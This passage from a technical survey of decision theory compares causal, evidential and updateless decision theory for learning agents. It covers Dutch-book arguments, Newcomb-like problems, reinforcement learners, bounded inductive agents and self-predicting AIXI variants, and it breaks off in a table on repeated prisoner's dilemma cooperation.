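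He also no longer thinks one can first settle how to evaluate actions and then add updatelessness. His main example is the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, in which the agent sees a full box only when it will one-box. A logical inductor comes to expect this, and it never observes the result of two-boxing after seeing a full box. A rich trader can therefore make two-boxing look very good or very bad, and so decide what the agent would do. If two-boxing looks very good, the agent would two-box on seeing a full box, yet it remains nearly certain that it would one-box.

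Demski's remedy is for the agent to consider that it may be the predictor's simulation. Suppose the agent is inclined to one-box, sees a full box and thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. It cares only about the real agent's payoff. One-boxing yields 10 either way. Two-boxing yields 11 if the agent is real, but only 1 if it is the simulation, because the real agent will then find the large box empty. Two-boxing therefore yields 6 on average, so even a causal agent takes one box.

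This works because the agent no longer assumes that its observation is true. In the diagrams behind Demski's theorem, an agent that conditions on an observation becomes certain of it, as does a logical inductor. Demski argues that if the agent may doubt its observation here, it may as well do so in every problem. A framework by Jessica Taylor allows such doubt, and a causal agent that assigns suitable probabilities to being each of its copies can follow the policies that an updateless agent would choose.

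Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that such an agent can also follow much worse policies. Suppose a driver is on a road with two intersections that look the same, and she cannot remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If her policy is always to leave, she knows she is at the first intersection. Driving on this once would take her to the second, where she would leave and get 0. She therefore sees no reason to change and gets 1, while an updateless driver never leaves and gets 2. The equation in Demski's title therefore does not hold exactly, and he accepted the correction.

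Demski still saw a way to learn about actions that the agent never observes itself taking. The agent can run its own program on the input "full box" and see that it would two-box. It can also observe that the real box is empty on the days when this is true. Together, these facts show that two-boxing is a bad policy, but a logical inductor does not use them when it estimates the value of an action. Demski had no algorithm that does, and he later added a note that he no longer endorses the direction of the post, though he stands by most of its observations. The updateless solution is also disputed, and posts that link to *CDT=EDT=UDT* include *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) and *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024).

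## Betting and learning arguments for equal expectations

An agent's counterfactual expectation for an action is the utility it expects if it were to take that action, under whatever rule it uses to evaluate counterfactuals. Its conditional expectation is the utility it expects given that it takes the action. Under CDT the two can differ when a predictor knows more than the agent. There are several arguments that a rational agent's two expectations should be equal.

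Most arguments for equal expectations use a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that, in the ordinary case, each bet is fair at the agent's own probabilities, and the loss appears only when the bets are added up. Other arguments start from what an agent would learn from experience. Both kinds apply to any rule for counterfactuals, whether or not it is based on physical causation.

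### A side bet on surviving Death

In a version of Death in Damascus where Death foresees the choice perfectly and fleeing carries no penalty, a traveller who follows CDT chooses each city with probability 0.5 and believes she has an even chance of surviving.

Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* adds a side bet, which the agent makes in the same act as choosing a city. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives. She gives herself a 0.5 chance of surviving, so she values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and takes it. Once she has chosen, but before anything else happens, the bookie offers her 0.5 for a promise to pay him 3 if she survives. She now expects to find Death in the city she chose, so she accepts.

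| | She dies | She survives |
|---|---|---|
| Side bet | −1 | 2 |
| Second deal | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

She knows the second deal is coming, but the bookie will offer it whether or not she makes the side bet, and she will accept it either way, so it does not affect her comparison. By her counterfactual expectations, the second deal is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so she would stop herself from accepting it if she could. A traveller who follows EDT expects to die in either city and refuses the side bet.

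Alex Appel objected that this works for Death in Damascus but not in general. His example is the robot that goes right only if a cosmic ray damages it. Going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. The robot's counterfactual expectation for going right is about −10, but its conditional expectation is about −1,010, because going right is a sign of damage. To exploit this gap, a bookie might sell it a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if it goes right undamaged. Going right with the bet is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which is better than going left. The robot now goes right on purpose, so going right is no longer a sign of damage and the gap disappears.

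Demski replied that the bets can be too small to change what the robot does. Suppose the ray has a probability of one in a million, and the robot explores by going right one time in a billion. Before the decision, the bookie charges a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 if the robot goes right and a ray has hit it. The bet is worth about two millionths, so the robot buys it. During the decision, the bookie offers to buy it back for a tenth of a millionth. A robot that is choosing to go left accepts, because the bet pays nothing if it goes left, and it loses 0.9 millionths overall.

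This reply does not quite give a sure loss. If the robot considered going right on purpose, it would still give the ray a probability of one in a million, so it would value the bet at two millionths and keep it. The bookie needs a bet that looks worthless during the decision whichever action the agent considers.

### The revised argument

Demski constructed such a bet in 2020. Write $C(a)$ for the agent's counterfactual expectation for action $a$, and $E(a)$ for its conditional expectation. The argument has four premises:

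1. Just before deciding, the agent gives some action $a$ a probability above zero, and $C(a)$ differs from $E(a)$.
2. Before the decision, the agent values bets by its ordinary probabilities.
3. During the decision, it values each option, including any bet attached to it, by counterfactual expectation.
4. The bets do not change the probability of $a$ or anything else in the original problem.

The bookie first offers a bet that is void unless the agent takes $a$. If the agent does take $a$ and receives utility $U$, the bet pays

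$$s\,\big(C(a) - U\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 if $C(a)$ is greater than $E(a)$ and −1 if it is smaller. By the second premise, the agent values the bet at

$$P(a)\,\big|C(a) - E(a)\big|.$$

This is positive, so the bookie can choose a price $2d$ below it, and the agent buys.

During the decision, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for $d$, so the agent can take each action with or without selling. If the agent considers $a$, it expects a utility of $C(a)$, so the bet is worth $s\,(C(a) - C(a)) = 0$ and selling gains $d$. If it considers any other action, the bet is void and selling again gains $d$. The agent therefore sells in every case and loses $d$ overall, since it paid $2d$ and received $d$.

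For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time and the agent gives one-boxing a probability of 0.02. The opaque box is full with probability 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0296. CDT's expectation for one-boxing is therefore 0.296, whereas the conditional expectation is 9.9. The bet pays $U - 0.296$ if the agent one-boxes, so beforehand it is worth 0.02 × (9.9 − 0.296), or about 0.19. The bookie sells it for 0.10 and buys it back for 0.05.

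The bookie has no inside information, because he needs to know only $C(a)$, $E(a)$ and $P(a)$, which the agent also knows. Demski rejects the objection that the agent is right to change its mind because it has learned which action it will take, arguing that no observation arrives between the two offers and that considering an action is not the same as knowing one will take it. Besides, an agent that will want to sell the bet whatever it learns should not buy it.

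A defender of CDT might also call this an ordinary conflict between earlier and later preferences, which EDT can have too. Demski replies that EDT has no such conflict when payoffs depend only on the actions the agent actually takes, as in the standard Newcomb problem. The possible histories form a tree, and choosing an action selects a branch without changing the payoffs on the others. When the agent evaluates a later action from the start, it multiplies the action's later expected utility by the probability of reaching that point, so it ranks the later actions the same way at both times. The guarantee does not cover XOR Blackmail or the transparent Newcomb problem, where the payoff also depends on what the agent would do in situations that may not arise.

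The fourth premise is more open to doubt, because a bet on one's own action may be a reason to take that action. Demski would shrink the bets, for instance by a factor of 1,000, though he admits that this is not completely convincing. The construction also partly addresses the problem, because selling adds the same amount $d$ to every action during the decision and so does not favour one action over another, even when two are tied.

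The most detailed objection was to the first premise. A commenter asked why a deterministic agent would give several actions a positive probability. Suppose the agent one-boxes only when it explores. When it deliberates, it takes both boxes and sells the bet, but taking both boxes voids the bet. The bet matters only when the agent explores, and then the exploration step may determine whether the agent sells, so the bookie has no sure profit.

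The agent might instead be uncertain because it expects to learn more before it acts. Its counterfactual expectation may then change after it buys the bet, so the bet may not look worthless when it decides how to act. If the bet refers to the agent's later expectations, the agent will not buy it, because it knows it won't take an action that looks worse at that point.

Demski accepted that an exploring agent may escape the loss. He replied that CDT is supposed to give good advice to any agent, including one that explores, but that here it advises the agent to accept a Dutch book. He added that a program with a logical inductor can be uncertain of its action without exploring, as the thief program is.

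Since a logical inductor may lose limited sums, Demski expects a weaker result for agents that use one, though he has not proved it. If a program can efficiently specify a sequence of actions whose probabilities stay above some fixed minimum, the gap between counterfactual and conditional expectations should shrink to zero.

Even if the argument succeeds, it requires only that the two kinds of expectation agree, so it does not favour EDT over CDT. Demski treats this agreement as a test for any theory of counterfactuals. He thinks a CDT agent, unlike an EDT agent, could pass the test and still cross the bridge in Troll Bridge, but he did not work this out in detail. The test is also awkward for timeless decision theory, a one-boxing forerunner of functional decision theory. If the predictor is good but knows less than the agent about what the agent will do, the theory has to recommend two-boxing,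 or an agent following it will lose money to the bookie.

### Paying for a box that is probably empty

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist gets less than a one-boxer but never agrees to a loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that she accepts at an expected loss, although she could decline it.

A seller has two boxes, each priced at \$1, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put \$3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. If the buyer takes a box, it therefore contains \$3 with probability 0.25, and his expected result is

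$$0.25 \times 3 - 1 = -0.25.$$

Under EDT, he buys nothing. Under CDT, he judges how likely each box is to be full without taking his own choice into account. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box is full with probability $p_0 + p_2$ and the second with probability $p_0 + p_1$. These two probabilities add up to $1 + p_0$, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Buying that box has a counterfactual expectation of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = \$0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

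Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for \$0.20. The buyer cannot commit himself in advance and expects to buy a box on Tuesday, losing \$0.25 on average, so he pays the \$0.20. He could have declined both offers and lost nothing. He would pay on Monday even if he followed EDT that day, as long as he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

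*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a related argument by Arif Ahmed. A common argument for two-boxing relies on the rule that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this rule also supports a similar rule for sequences of choices. The buyer who pays on Monday breaks the rule for sequences, since he knows that declining twice would leave him 20 cents richer.

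### Whether the buyer should randomise

The obvious defence is that the buyer can make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin. He then finds \$3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer give several answers to this defence.

First, the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, she can replace the \$3 with any amount between \$2 and $\$2/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. At 55% accuracy, she could use \$2.10. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents, but the seller gains 5.5 cents on average. The buyer is safe only if he is completely unpredictable, which is impossible for a deterministic program whose code the seller has read.

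CDT also never gives him a positive reason to toss a coin. He is at best indifferent between the boxes, and he could follow CDT while breaking every tie alphabetically. If the first box always holds an extra cent, he may not be indifferent.

Ratificationists do require randomisation, because taking each box with probability 0.5 is the only ratifiable choice in the original offer. Suppose the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. Then the buyer has no ratifiable option, because if he knows he will toss a coin, he would rather buy nothing. This version does not reliably take money from an ordinary CDT buyer, who may suspect that both boxes are empty and decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a version in which the seller watches for a coin toss and removes the money if she sees one. Tossing a coin now causes a loss, so CDT advises against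 it, and the buyer faces the original problem again.

A forum commenter thought it unfair for a predictor to react to an agent's randomising, and would let the predictor see only samples of the agent's actions. Oesterheld disagreed, because an agent's action probabilities are part of its behaviour. But he conceded that a ratifiable choice always exists if the payoff depends only on the agent's action and finitely many such samples. The expected payoff then varies continuously with the agent's strategy, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

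The case also requires a seller who knows more than the buyer. If the buyer takes each box with probability 0.5 and the seller knows only that, the seller can't predict the choice correctly more than half the time. The offer therefore does not conflict with Demski's theorem, in which the agent's draw is independent of everything upstream of it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two ways to repair CDT. One is for the buyer to follow the policy he would have chosen on Monday. This prevents the certain loss but not the average loss in the single offer. It is also unclear what the rule implies if the buyer's wife, who shares his beliefs and bank account, receives Monday's offer instead.

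The other is to use several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Under one distribution the first box is probably empty, and under another the second is, so the buyer declines both. The rule still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays 1 more under every distribution. A defender of two-boxing can avoid the seller's trap this way, but only by giving up the idea that an agent maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution.

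*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) also derives betting losses for CDT, but from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an agent may wake more than once without remembering the earlier occasion. It traces these losses to CDT letting outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence her decision. For example, the traveller is certain that Death will find her, but survival still counts for half of her expected utility.

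### Expectations that experience keeps correcting

Arguments that don't involve bets can also expose a gap. In 2018 Demski proposed that an agent's counterfactual expectations should not be systematically correctable, meaning that no efficient method should be able to improve them indefinitely. He modelled this condition on the one for logical inductors.

He started from a weaker requirement. Supposing something true should lead only to truths, so supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should leave arithmetic unchanged. For an agent that fully understands its situation, the counterfactual expectation for the action it takes should therefore match what happens. An agent that is still learning cannot meet this standard every day. But if it faces similar situations repeatedly, its forecasts for the actions it takes should not be consistently too high or too low.

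Demski's example is a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying, so the agent always scores 0. Suppose its counterfactuals imply that the other move would have scored 1 each time. Before choosing, the agent does not know which move would win, and it learns that this depends on its choice. It therefore plays whichever move it least expects itself to play, and its behaviour becomes pseudorandom. Its counterfactual expectation for each move approaches 1/2, although it never wins.

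If declining to play pays 1/4 each round, a CDT agent with these expectations still plays, because 1/2 is more than 1/4. It gets 0 over 1,000 rounds. An EDT agent expects 0 from either move, so it declines to play and gets 250. The CDT agent knows that it gets 0 whenever it plays, but it does not use this knowledge when it chooses.

This is a strange mistake for an ordinary causal decision theorist. If the opponent sees the move, his reply is an effect of it, so CDT should expect 0 as well. The example comes from a framework that allows any rule for counterfactuals, including bad ones. Ordinary CDT gives the same figures only if the opponent foresees the move instead of seeing it. LICDT would decline to play in either case, as long as the opponent also beats it on its exploration steps.

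Sam Eisenstat regards such games as unfair environments, in which no agent can do well when judged by what the other move would have earned. Demski blames the counterfactuals instead. On his view, an agent whose opponent can see its move gets 0 whichever move it makes, and it should expect this. Which view one accepts determines whether equal expectations are a restriction on decision problems or a requirement on the design of agents.

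### Trusting one's own choices

A similar equality appears as an assumption in results about self-trust. These results, also called tiling results, describe when an agent has no wish to replace its own way of choosing. Eisenstat proved one for agents that use a logical inductor. Under his assumptions, the agent does not come to prefer another agent's sequence of actions to its own.

His main assumption is that the agent learns to expect the same utility from "whichever action I choose" as from the particular action it chooses. This must hold even if someone has tampered with a finite part of its past actions. For example, if the agent's best action has an expected utility of 0.7, it must also expect 0.7 before it knows which action that is. The matching-pennies player violates this assumption because it expects 1/2 from each move but 0 from the game.

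An agent can meet the assumption by predicting its action accurately, but some situations prevent this. For example, a prize might shrink as the agent becomes more confident about what it will do. The assumption also holds if each action's counterfactual expectation equals its conditional expectation. If the counterfactual expectations of two actions differed clearly, the agent could work out which it would choose. The actions it is still unsure about must therefore have nearly equal counterfactual expectations, say 0.7. If their conditional expectations are also 0.7, the average of these is 0.7, as the assumption requires.

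The conditional expectations don't have to be equal. Two equally likely actions could have expectations of 0.6 and 0.8, which also average 0.7. Demski finds this possibility odd but has no strong argument against it.

Eisenstat's theorem also does not show that the agent would leave its own program unchanged. Counterfactual mugging, for example, satisfies the theorem's assumptions. In this problem, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for 1. If it lands heads, she pays the agent 10 if it would have paid on tails. Once the agent has seen tails, it gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, it would like to become an agent that pays, since this is worth 4.5 on average. Appel's result does cover self-modification and starts from almost the same assumption, but Demski describes it as very preliminary.

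Appel's proof about asymptotic decision theory shows more clearly how the equality helps. The second filter in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* compares the utility a hypothesis predicts for an action with the agent's conditional expectation for that action. To pass, the difference multiplied by the probability that the agent will use the hypothesis must tend to zero. A difference of 5 counts as only 0.005 for a hypothesis the agent uses one day in 1,000. Without this weighting, a rich trader could keep the agent from ever trying a hypothesis, as in the 5-and-10 problem.

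If the agent kept using a hypothesis that clearly failed a filter, traders could profit by betting against its use. So the hypotheses in regular use pass the filters, and each promises at least about as much as the true one, since the agent would otherwise have used the true one. The comparison keeps each promise close to a conditional expectation, and a separate test against experience keeps that expectation close to what the agent receives. The agent therefore gets nearly as much as the true hypothesis promises. If promises and conditional expectations could differ, an attractive false promise could mislead the agent indefinitely.

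Appel could not extend the proof to a growing list of hypotheses, because the permitted errors would have to shrink faster as the list grew, and the filters might then reject the true hypothesis.

### The collapse lemma

A related result applies to CDT when it is stated in terms of counterfactual sentences. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco argues that once an agent updates on her act, her probabilities for counterfactuals about that act become equal to ordinary conditional probabilities. Fusco's argument uses only assumptions that both defenders and critics of CDT accept.

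The central step is short. Write $A > S$ for "if the agent did $A$, $S$ would be true". When she does $A$, this sentence is true exactly when $S$ is true, so

$$P(A > S \mid A) = P(S \mid A).$$

After the agent does $A$ and learns that she did, the left-hand side is her new probability for the counterfactual. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent may begin with a probability of 0.5 for "if I took one box, it would be full". If the predictor is 99% accurate, this probability rises to 0.99 once she has taken one box. The first Dutch book depends on the same kind of change, because the traveller makes the side bet using her old probability of surviving and accepts the second deal using her new one.

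A defender of CDT can reply that an agent has to choose before she updates. The lemma also concerns only the act she performs. After taking one box, she thinks it 99% likely that the opaque box would also have been full if she had taken both, so she still believes that two-boxing would have paid 1 more. Updating on the act therefore makes the EDT and CDT expectations for that act equal, but it doesn't make the two theories recommend the same act.

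### Actions the agent almost never takes

None of these arguments constrains what an agent believes about actions it almost never takes. In the revised Dutch book, the agent will pay at most $P(a)\,|C(a) - E(a)|$ for the bet. If the two expectations differ by 10 and the action has a probability of one in a million, this is 0.00001. If the probability is zero, the agent will pay nothing.

Demski tried to extend the argument to such actions by defining their conditional expectations as limits, as Taylor's conditional oracles do. The bookie could then pay the agent a little to accept a bet on $a$ and charge it for cancelling the bet during the decision. The agent would rather take $a$ and pay to cancel than take $a$ and keep the bet, but it does neither, so the bookie never collects the fee.

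The principle about correctable expectations has the same limitation, because an agent that never takes an action has no outcomes from which to correct its expectations about that action. For the same reason, the principle does not require the agent to open the scary door. In XOR Blackmail, an agent that refuses and an agent that pays can each correctly predict the results of its own choice and still disagree about the other option. One could require CDT's expectations to be the limit of the expectations of agents that occasionally take every action, but Demski has no independent argument for this.

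He suggests that in some environments the gap would close on its own. Suppose an agent knows that no action is a trap and cares enough about the future. If its conditional expectation for an action is much higher than its counterfactual one, the action is worth testing because the higher figure might be right. The agent then takes the action often enough to find out, and the two expectations converge. This is a conjecture, and it does not cover agents that are short-sighted or fear a trap. Such an agent may keep the gap forever, though its conditional expectation for the untried action then also rests on little evidence.

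## Whether other learning agents reach the same result

LIEDT and LICDT both take two boxes when a logical inductor gives them their own action probabilities and the predictor cannot predict their exploration better than they can. Neither condition depends much on logic or proofs. Other learning agents meet only one condition, or meet both in a different way, so their behaviour helps show what each condition contributes.

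### Learning from rewards alone

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trying actions and observing the rewards, usually in an environment that reacts only to its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that also react to the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which it chooses each action. Its main example is a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, careful driving would probably turn out better. But if other drivers know that such cars are always careful, they may cut them off, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than one would expect from the random trials.

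Their version of Newcomb's problem works in the same way. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing gives a reward of 10 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is $10p$. Two-boxing gives 15 with probability $p$ and 5 otherwise, so its expected reward is $10p + 5$. Two-boxing is better by 5 at every value of $p$, but an agent that always one-boxes gets 10 a round and an agent that always two-boxes gets 5.

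The agents keep a running estimate of the reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy agent takes that action except on a small share ε of rounds, when it tries another. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimate and $\beta$ is a "temperature" that falls over time, so the agent increasingly favors actions with higher estimates.

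Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that the agent's estimates become accurate for the limiting policy and it eventually takes the action it estimates to be best almost all the time. If the limiting policy still gave a substantial probability to an inferior action, the agent would eventually estimate that the action was worse and almost stop taking it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Against a copy that has the same policy but randomizes independently, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves, so in a prisoner's dilemma the agent can converge only to defection.

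This agent has no logical inductor, no causal diagram and no beliefs about its own policy. Once its policy settles, all its rewards come from roughly the same policy, which has much the same effect as knowing that policy. Implementability is part of the set-up, because the environment reacts to the policy and the action but cannot predict which action the agent will draw from the policy. If the predictor instead predicts the action with a fixed accuracy, the reward depends only on the action. This is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the agent learns to one-box if the predictor is accurate enough, as LIEDT and LICDT do.

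### Policies that never settle

The theorem applies only if the policy converges. A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards vary continuously with the policy, but the agent may be unable to reach it. Suppose Death knows the traveller's policy, and she gets 10 if she avoids him and 0 if she doesn't, with no penalty for fleeing. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy agent always strongly favours one city, so it never adopts this policy and its own policy cannot converge. Death is nearly always waiting in the city the agent favours, so the agent averages close to 0, while an even mixture would average 5.

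A softmax agent can do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and this is also the best policy. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, softmax agents reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each action equally often, and an agent near that policy learns to move away from it. They prove that softmax agents of a suitable kind almost surely never converge to that policy. They conjecture that the same is true in rock-paper-scissors when a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. In their simulations of this game, ε-greedy agents switched from one favourite move to another, and kept each favourite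 for longer than the one before.

An unsettled policy can even favour one-boxing. Suppose an ε-greedy agent estimates each action's value as the plain average of its past rewards, and has mostly one-boxed so far. Its estimate for one-boxing is then about 10. When it explores by two-boxing, it earns about 15 because the predictor expects it to one-box. Once its estimate for two-boxing rises above 10, it starts to two-box deliberately. The predictor then expects two-boxing, so the reward falls to about 5, and the estimate soon drops below 10 again. The agent then returns to one-boxing. About half of its two-boxing rounds are exploratory and earn 15, and the other half are deliberate and earn 5, so its estimate for two-boxing stays near 10. The agent two-boxes in only about 2ε of all rounds and earns nearly 10 a round.

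The theorems about long-run action frequencies allow this pattern. Under them, an action can remain rare even if it gives a higher reward whenever the agent explores it, as long as it would give a lower reward than the usual action if the agent always took it. LIEDT avoids the cycle because it knows its current action probabilities and estimates rewards given those probabilities, so it can tell that two-boxing gives a higher reward in both phases. Here an agent that knows less about itself gets more reward, although if it starts out two-boxing, it will usually keep doing so.

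Learners can also assign values to whole policies rather than single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results that such a learner converges to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those it considers, which in this problem is one-boxing. As in Demski's framework, the result depends heavily on whether the agent scores actions or policies.

### Testing promises instead of estimating counterfactuals

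Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem of untaken actions by never assigning them a reward. In each of a series of rounds, their agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable by a program within some time limit. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for it.

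The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The total shortfall of the rewards below the promises on these tests must grow without limit.

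For example, suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts and always chose the better option could not exist, because whichever option it chose, it would know that the other paid more.

A BRIA learns to take the first option. One hypothesis recommends this option and correctly promises 1/2 every time, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must receive at least 1/2 on average. The second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the first in almost every round. It never has to decide what the second option would have paid.

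Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its current wealth if that is lower. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round. These allowances add up to an infinite amount for each hypothesis, although the total paid out per round shrinks to zero. A discredited hypothesis can therefore always accumulate enough wealth to be tested again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do.

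The auction resembles a logical inductor's market, but in the 5-and-10 problem no rich trader can keep the agent from taking the 10, because a low promise for the 10 has no effect. Any hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises its full value will eventually win a round, and the agent then receives the promised amount.

By the same reasoning, a BRIA learns to one-box if the predictor always foresees its action. The hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises 10 is always right, and the agent gets only 1 whenever it two-boxes. Both remain true during the auction's tests, because the auction is deterministic and the predictor can foresee them. (As before, the rewards can be divided by 11 to keep them between 0 and 1.)

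The result changes if the predictor knows only the odds of a random draw and the agent uses such draws for its tests. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99. Two-boxing yields 10.9 on average and one-boxing yields 9.9. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises 10.5 would exceed its promise on such tests, so the agent would have no grounds for rejecting it and could not keep one-boxing. The criterion does not specify which kind of test to use.

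Oesterheld and colleagues are reluctant to require random draws. A common standard in the learning literature is low regret, meaning that the agent's total reward does not fall far short of what some fixed alternative would have earned. They give a version of Newcomb's problem in which one-boxing pays $1/4 + p/2$ and two-boxing pays $p/4$ more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 3/4 a round but has a regret of 1/4, while one that always two-boxes earns 1/4 and has no regret. A rule that minimises regret therefore selects the policy with the lowest reward.

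### Cooperation through coordinated tests

When two BRIAs play a game against each other repeatedly, they can come close to almost any pattern of play in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can both cooperate in nearly every round or both defect in nearly every round. Each agent considers only its payoff in the current round, so neither cooperates to avoid later punishment.

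In the proof, both players cooperate on most rounds and test nothing. On a few rounds, one player tests hypotheses that promise more than she currently expects, while the other makes whichever move is worst for her. With the payoffs used earlier, a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 11 is tested only when the other player also defects, so it earns 1 each time and loses credibility. It would have earned 11 on an ordinary round, but players never test hypotheses on those rounds, so cooperation survives.

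Cooperation therefore depends on the players coordinating their tests. If each player chose her test rounds at random, independently of the other's behaviour, the tests would usually fall on rounds when the other cooperated. The hypothesis that recommends defection would then earn nearly 11, and the player would start following it. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast BRIAs with regret-minimising learners, which necessarily end up defecting.

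### Agents with a model of themselves

Value-based learners and BRIAs need no model of their own behaviour. Other work adds such a model to AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its own decision-making as separate from the world it predicts.

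Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), also predicts its own actions. At each step it takes the action that has the highest value if it afterwards acts as it predicts. It gradually learns that it keeps choosing well and uses this to evaluate later steps, so it does not have to plan far ahead. It has separate hypotheses about the environment and about its own policy. According to Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), it revises its hypotheses about the environment based only on its observations, and those about its policy based only on its actions.

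Self-AIXI therefore learns nothing from its own action about which environment it is in. In a single game against a copy, its own cooperation gives it no evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it defects. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that one way of defining Self-AIXI's action values makes it a one-step causal decision theorist. Repeated play could change this if the agent's hypotheses allow its observations to depend on its current action. If it explored and the copy always matched its move, it could learn to expect this, as LICDT does.

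How well Self-AIXI learns is also uncertain. Catt and colleagues showed that it comes to match AIXI if its predictions of its own actions become accurate, but they did not prove that its actual policy is among its hypotheses. Later work fills this gap with reflective oracles. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead makes the agent explore by taking a uniformly random action with a small probability $\tau$ at each step. With this change, the agent's performance provably comes close to optimal without the unproved assumptions. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to collect the right data.

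### A model of the agent and its world together

Meulemans and colleagues go a step further and merge the two sets of hypotheses. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", which describes both the agent's behaviour and everything else. The agent updates on its own action $a$ just as it does on an observation. If $h$ is the history so far and $w(\lambda \mid h)$ is the weight of universe $\lambda$, the new weight is

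$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)},$$

where $\lambda(a \mid h)$ is the probability of $a$ in that universe and $\rho(a \mid h)$ is its average over all universes. The agent uses these new weights to predict what will follow from $a$, so it follows EDT by design. A causal version would leave out this update. Meulemans and colleagues prefer EDT partly because it opens new routes to cooperation, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

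If the true universe, including the agent's own policy, is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its own actions become accurate. It may still cooperate with a copy forever, although one might expect accurate self-prediction to lead it to stop treating its action as evidence and to defect.

Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each initially gives probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same range of deterministic policies. The agents are identical and always make the same move, but they don't know this.

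Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from this range defects in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who does so too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the agents cooperate if

$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1 + m_k}.$$

Each round of matching moves is further evidence that the other is a copy, so the required $\alpha$ falls. If $m_k$ halves each round at first, the figures are:

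| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | $\alpha$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.059 |

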